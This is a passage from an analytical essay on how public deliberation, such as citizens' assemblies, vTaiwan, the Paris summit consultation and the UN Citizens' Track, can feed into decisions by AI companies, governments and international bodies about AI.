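All these rules concern how a model behaves once a company has decided to build it. They do not settle whether the company should build a more powerful one, how quickly, or who should receive the income. An employer could replace its entire staff with a model that is polite, impartial and accessible to people with disabilities. A developer could also gain great economic power by selling a model that, in every conversation, follows the principle against ruling humans.

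Neither company's process allowed people to address these questions. Anthropic's invitation began "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which takes the chatbot for granted. OpenAI's survey covered only how its models should respond, and its earlier grants for democratic experiments excluded jobs and the distribution of wealth. Meta's Community Forums covered how chatbots, agents and AI glasses should work. No AI company appears to have held a public process on the pace of development, the decision to build more powerful systems or the division of profits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover organisational or governance decisions and could do harm by distracting from them.

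Anthropic has itself expressed doubts about the pace of AI development. Askell and colleagues write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They describe the company's strategy as a bet that developing AI is better than staying out. Nobody asked people outside the company whether to make that bet, though they will share the losses if it goes wrong.

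No single AI company controls the pace of the industry or has the authority to decide how a country taxes or shares the profits from AI. If participants in a company's consultation voted for a slowdown, its competitors could carry on. These are reasons for governments to ask the public as well. But each company decides what evidence of safety it needs before a release and how long outside testers may examine a model. It could put those questions to a citizens' assembly, let critics help write the briefing, and promise in advance to answer every recommendation publicly. If members then asked for three more months of testing, the company would have to delay its product or explain why it would not.

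## How does public input reach governments and international bodies?

Governments can tax AI companies, set safety rules for a whole industry and negotiate with other countries, so they can act on questions that company consultations leave out. But carrying out a recommendation takes more steps in government than in a company. A ministry may have to draft a bill, a parliament may have to pass it, and other countries may have to agree before it has much effect. How many of these steps a recommendation gets through depends largely on what the commissioning body promised before the deliberation began.

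### Five routes, from weakest to strongest

Publishing a report requires almost nothing of the commissioning body beyond permission to publish. The Swiss assembly of November 2025 published its proposals this way for anyone to use, with no requirement that anyone read them.

For a hearing, the commissioning body has to name the officials who will attend and set a date before the decision. In 2023, members of the People's Panel on AI spent four days following the UK's AI Safety Summit and questioned experts who had taken part in it. Davies (2026), whose organisation Connected by Data ran the panel, says in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that this helped members relate their recommendations to the summit's debates. A hearing guarantees that officials listen to the public, but it doesn't require them to change anything.

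A duty to reply in public requires a deadline, a named official and a promise to accept each recommendation or explain why not. Ireland's government, for example, promised its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 that it would respond to each report within four months and arrange a debate in parliament, though it missed the deadline for several.

Promising a vote requires more preparation, because the commissioning body has to decide who will vote, what majority will be enough and who will turn the recommendation into legal text. British Columbia promised a referendum on whatever electoral system its 2004 citizens' assembly proposed, and required 60% support. The proposal failed in 2005 with 57.7%. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention "without filter", but ministers and parliament then weakened many of them. An assembly therefore needs to know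 whether the vote will be on its own text or on a ministry's version.

Public input can be binding only if the commissioning body has the legal authority and the money to do whatever participants decide. The mayor of Gdańsk, in Poland, promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of an assembly's members supported. He could do this because the assemblies considered local matters such as flooding. National governments have less freedom, since most constitutions do not let a parliament hand its lawmaking power to a group chosen by lottery. A minister could still agree to be bound on decisions the law leaves to her, such as which AI systems her department buys.

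Of these examples, only the Swiss assembly and the People's Panel are about AI. The examples suggest that a duty to reply is a reasonable minimum for a government consulting the public on transformative AI. It demands little of the government and leaves elected politicians in charge, but stops them from silently ignoring a proposal. A stronger promise makes sense when the question is narrow enough for the government to know in advance that it could accept any answer.

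### Taiwan

vTaiwan began in 2014–15, when a government minister asked volunteers from the civic technology movement g0v to help the public discuss laws for the digital economy. Participants first gather facts and opinions online, often with Polis. Organisers then take the points of agreement to a livestreamed meeting of officials, companies and other interested groups, and the responsible ministry decides whether to draft a rule.

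The Uber discussion followed this pattern. In 2016 the transport ministry introduced a category of app-booked taxi service with professionally licensed drivers and insurance, which matched some of what both groups on Polis wanted. But the dispute continued. Uber kept working with unlicensed drivers, left Taiwan for two months in 2017 when fines rose, and came back using licensed rental cars.

Supporters of vTaiwan often say that it had handled 26 issues by 2018 and that about 80% of them led to government action. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because "action" can mean a new law or only a ministry's decision to issue guidance. Issues also generally reached the platform only if a ministry was willing to discuss them, so the high rate does not show that the public could influence officials on other issues.

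Critics make a more basic complaint, that the government has no obligation to follow the results or even respond to them. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped establish vTaiwan, was one of these critics. Use of the platform also declined after 2018. It depended on volunteers and a few sympathetic ministers, and most of its subjects were technical questions that divided companies more than political parties. On Join, Taiwan's official petition website, the responsible ministry must answer any proposal that receives 5,000 signatures. But petitions involve no deliberation, so neither system offered both deliberation and a guaranteed reply.

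In March 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs held a separate deliberation on AI with Stanford's deliberative polling team. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists it as a poll on using AI to improve information integrity. The ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 people went on to discuss the subject by video in small groups. Fake advertisements were a pressing concern at the time because criminals were using AI-generated images of celebrities to sell fraudulent investments. Participants supported stronger duties for large online platforms.

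In July 2024 the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. It requires large advertising platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement, tell users, and quickly remove fraudulent advertisements after official notice. Platforms that fail to act can be fined and may have to compensate victims. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister during the deliberation, has presented the law as a result of it.

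Only part of the law can be credited to the deliberation. Taiwan had already amended its law on investment advice in 2023, the year before the poll, to make platforms identify the people behind investment advertisements, remove fraudulent advertisements and share liability for losses. The 2024 act extended this approach to other kinds of fraud. The cabinet approved the draft act in May, less than two months after the deliberation, as part of a package of four anti-fraud bills. Officials had probably begun work on a package of that size before March. Fraud was also costing voters a lot of money, which gave every party a reason to act.

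The deliberation may still have affected how easily the law passed, more than what was in it. If platforms had objected that identity checks were intrusive or amounted to censorship, a minister could have cited the deliberation by several hundred randomly chosen citizens in reply. A draft of the bill from February 2024 would help show whether the deliberation influenced the law's content, because it would show whether the rules on advertisers were already there.

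### The consultation before the Paris summit

From September to December 2024, The Future Society and four French partners consulted more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts in partnership with the AI Action Summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Citizens took part through an open website, while The Future Society led the work with experts. Support was broad for AI in research, medicine and disaster management, but opinion was more divided on its use in education, public administration and weapons.

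The organisers identified five priorities and made specific proposals for each. About 60 countries then endorsed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The table compares each of the main proposals with its closest match in the declaration or elsewhere.

| Proposal from the consultation | Closest official result |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI risks | A UN scientific panel, which governments had already agreed to create in September 2024 |
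| A report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments | None in the declaration |
| A task force on disruption to the labour market | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs |
| A public ranking of AI models by energy efficiency, and compulsory efficiency standards | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
| A shared initiative for AI in the public interest | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI |

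None of the outcomes can be confidently traced to the consultation, even in the several rows that look like successes. The French organisers had chosen public-interest AI, the future of work and global governance as themes before the consultation began, so the declaration would probably have covered them anyway. Diplomats from dozens of countries were already negotiating when the consultation's results came out on 9 December, nine weeks before the summit. The declaration contains no equivalent of the report card or the compulsory standards, the proposals that would have constrained companies most.

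The organisers also combined citizens' and experts' contributions into one list, so it is unclear which proposals came from the public. The proposal for a report card on corporate commitments sounds like it came from people who follow AI policy professionally. Separate lists would have shown where citizens and experts differed. The summit's hosts could then have replied to each list, though they had not promised to.

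### Washington, D.C., and Ireland

In 2025 Washington, D.C., used Deliberation.io, the platform that Enríquez, Pei and Pentland recommend, to ask residents about its AI policy. Uptake is in some ways easier to achieve in a city government than at a summit. A 2024 order from the mayor had set out values that AI in city services must meet, including accountability, transparency and privacy, so officials could compare what residents wanted with an existing policy and change the rules themselves. But using the platform counts as uptake only if the city also changes a rule or a purchase because of what residents wrote.

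Ireland has not yet decided whether to hold a public deliberation on AI. In December 2025 the parliament's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence made 85 recommendations in its first interim report, including a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee repeated the call in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. That day its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, said that the government "must establish" such an assembly, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Geoghegan belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties.

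The government had not acted on the first recommendation after six months. A committee cannot convene an assembly itself. Irish assemblies normally need a resolution of both houses of parliament, which a government with a majority can pass or delay.

Geoghegan argued that earlier assemblies had created momentum for action on difficult issues. The best-known Irish examples led to referendums, on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018. Both issues required a change to the constitution, so a referendum was the obvious next step after the assembly reported. Most rules for AI need no referendum, and the European Union decides many of them. The resolution setting up an Irish assembly on AI would therefore need to specify the next step, for example by requiring ministers to reply within four months. The assembly would also need a narrower remit than "AI, digitalisation and technology", which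 is as broad as the subject that left members of Climate Assembly UK short of time.

### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 as a yearly meeting open to every member state. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

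The UN's consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The priorities of an international meeting can therefore depend on who is consulted. But the people who respond to a UN consultation mostly belong to organisations with a position on AI, so their priorities may not match the public's either.

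Davies and Colom (2025) argued in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* that hearing from citizens could set the new meeting apart from the many other AI conferences. This idea became the Citizens' Track on AI. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes its two parts. Communities around the world would hold their own assemblies on AI, adapted to local customs about who speaks and when. An "institutional interface" would then carry the results to national, regional and global decision-makers, who would set aside time to consider them.

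The UN had already published a draft agenda for its 2026 meeting when Davies made his submission, so he kept his proposals for that meeting within the agenda's structure. He asked for exhibition space for the results of existing public dialogues, speaking slots for people from those dialogues, and video links so that citizens elsewhere could question experts in Geneva. He proposed that after the meeting, the UN identify questions that needed public deliberation and invite assemblies to report back in 2027. In the longer term, he wanted a global civic assembly to contribute to the agenda and a standing mechanism to track what happened to the public's input.

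The first Dialogue's main conclusions did not include the proposal. The campaign launched the Track at a roundtable on 7 July, which Connected by Data (2026) says the Geneva Graduate Institute hosted. A workshop on how to run it followed on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Of the 180 people who attended that day's programme of events, 19 represented governments. The Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary on 8 September, and UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise and wider implications, divides in access and capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Citizens' deliberation is not one of the four, and although the fourth includes "multistakeholder engagement", in UN practice that usually means companies, universities and campaign groups.

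Emrys Schoemaker, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, said the forum had "left industry and citizens outside the room". His institute helped to organise the Track's launch, so he had an interest in pointing out this gap. Five civil society coalitions found a similar gap, with few opportunities for governments and other participants to talk directly, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). If organisations with staff in Geneva struggled to get an answer from a minister, a village assembly would find it even harder.

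### Would a Citizens' Track work?

The objection that governments already speak for their citizens at the UN is weak where people cannot vote freely, and even in democracies AI policy decides few elections. However, the governments that represent their people least could also decide who may hold an assembly and what it may say. An interface that accepted every report would soon receive some written by officials. The interface could require each assembly to publish how it recruited members, what they read and what the minority thought, and decline to use reports that omit this.

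The results are also hard to combine. The campaign hopes to support hundreds of community assemblies, and no delegate will read hundreds of reports. Whoever summarises them will have great influence over what the public appears to want. If every assembly answered one common question as well as those it chose for itself, part of the summary would be easy to check.

The campaign also has its own priorities. When the UN consultation asked for up to four priority themes, Davies selected capacity-building, AI's wider implications, compatible approaches to governance, and transparency with human oversight. He did not select safety, which most groups other than governments ranked first. His reasons are sensible, but he gave them before the assemblies had met. A community that worries most about losing control of AI should be able to say so without fitting its concern into a theme about participation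 or access.

Even a successful Track would connect the public to a body with little power. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also criticise the absence of the United States, home to several of the leading AI developers. Any recommendation to slow the most advanced AI would have to reach the US government by another route. They want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities, along with recurring regional meetings with their own mandate and resources. Regional meetings might also make governments more likely to adopt recommendations, because neighbouring countries could agree on a rule without waiting for all 193.

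The UN appointed the co-chairs of the next Dialogue on 16 October 2026, 28 weeks before it is due to meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A new global citizens' assembly could hardly finish in time to influence the agenda. The one that met early in 2026 needed about three months for its sessions alone, and organisers have to recruit and translate before the sessions start. Community assemblies answering a shared question could finish in time if the co-chairs published the question by January, set a deadline in March and promised a written reply. That reply could also matter to talks on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's main digital agreement, which governments will review at the end of 2027. The Dialogue's summaries are expected to inform those talks, according to Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through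 Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*.

### Months of deliberation, weeks of change

The UN's first round of consultation began in January 2026, and the co-chairs' summary appeared eight months later. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how, within weeks, leading researchers and AI executives were publicly warning about increasingly capable systems and disagreeing over whether to slow their development. None of the summary's four areas of agreement is about the pace of AI development. An assembly that had spent the spring preparing for the Geneva agenda might have had little to say about whether to slow it, which was the main dispute that autumn.

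National processes are quicker but still take months. The Swiss assembly's report came out three months after its first weekend, and recruitment took additional time before that. The Belgian panel reported too late to influence the EU's AI Act. The leading companies release new models several times a year, so a new generation of AI can arrive after members have learned about the last one but before they vote.

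The delay matters less when the decision itself is slow. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposal for the AI Act into law, and an assembly could have met at several points without delaying it. Decisions about taxes on AI companies, support for people who lose their jobs, and international treaties are also slow. The delay is a bigger problem for decisions made in days or weeks, such as whether to let a company release a model after a worrying test, or whether to suspend one after an accident.

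Deliberation is a small part of the delay. The Swiss assembly met for four days, and most of the remaining months went on preparation, recruitment and writing. In a government process, the official reply would add more time. A standing panel removes much of this delay because organisers recruit and brief its members before anyone knows which decision will come up. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its members serve for 18 months, choose subjects for separate citizens' assemblies and check what politicians do with the recommendations. The council does not specialise in AI, but a national government could adapt the model.

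Suppose a government recruits 300 people by lottery to serve 18-month terms and replaces a third of them every six months. They learn how AI companies test their models and spend two weekends a year agreeing on general principles, such as what evidence a developer should provide before a release. When a company announces a model that failed a safety test, 40 members meet for two evenings to apply the principles to the case. The other 260 receive the arguments for and against and vote online within a week. The vote has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the government should treat a close result as a tie.

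Standing panels have problems that a single assembly avoids. Members who study AI for a year come to resemble specialists, and their views may move away from the public's. Organisers could measure this by putting the same questions to a fresh random sample each year. Companies also have more time to find and lobby members, so members' names should stay private while they serve. An 18-month term would also put off many people with young children or irregular shifts unless the pay and timetable suited them.

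Rapid online rounds can collect public input faster than discussion can. Participants in the workshop on 8 July wanted "agile and continuous" arrangements to match the speed of AI, and a platform such as Polis can collect thousands of votes in days. But these votes would mostly be first reactions, which are a poor guide on an unfamiliar question such as how much risk to accept from a system that can improve itself.

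A short process can still involve real discussion if the question is familiar to participants. In 2025 England's Department for Education commissioned a dialogue on generative AI in schools. Connected by Data gave teachers materials to use in their own classrooms, and more than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks. Davies reports that pupils stressed the importance of pupil-teacher relationships, and that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. This is the organisers' own account, and the department may have had other reasons for the change. The conditions were also unusually good, because pupils knew the subject from experience, teachers already had them in class, and the department was revising a document it controlled.

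Few questions about transformative AI offer all those advantages, so a standing panel with online votes seems a better answer to the problem of speed than online votes alone. If only a minister can convene the panel, however, she may leave it out of the decisions most awkward for her. The rules could instead require a meeting whenever a model passes a set capability level or causes a serious accident, and let a quarter of the members request one at any other time.
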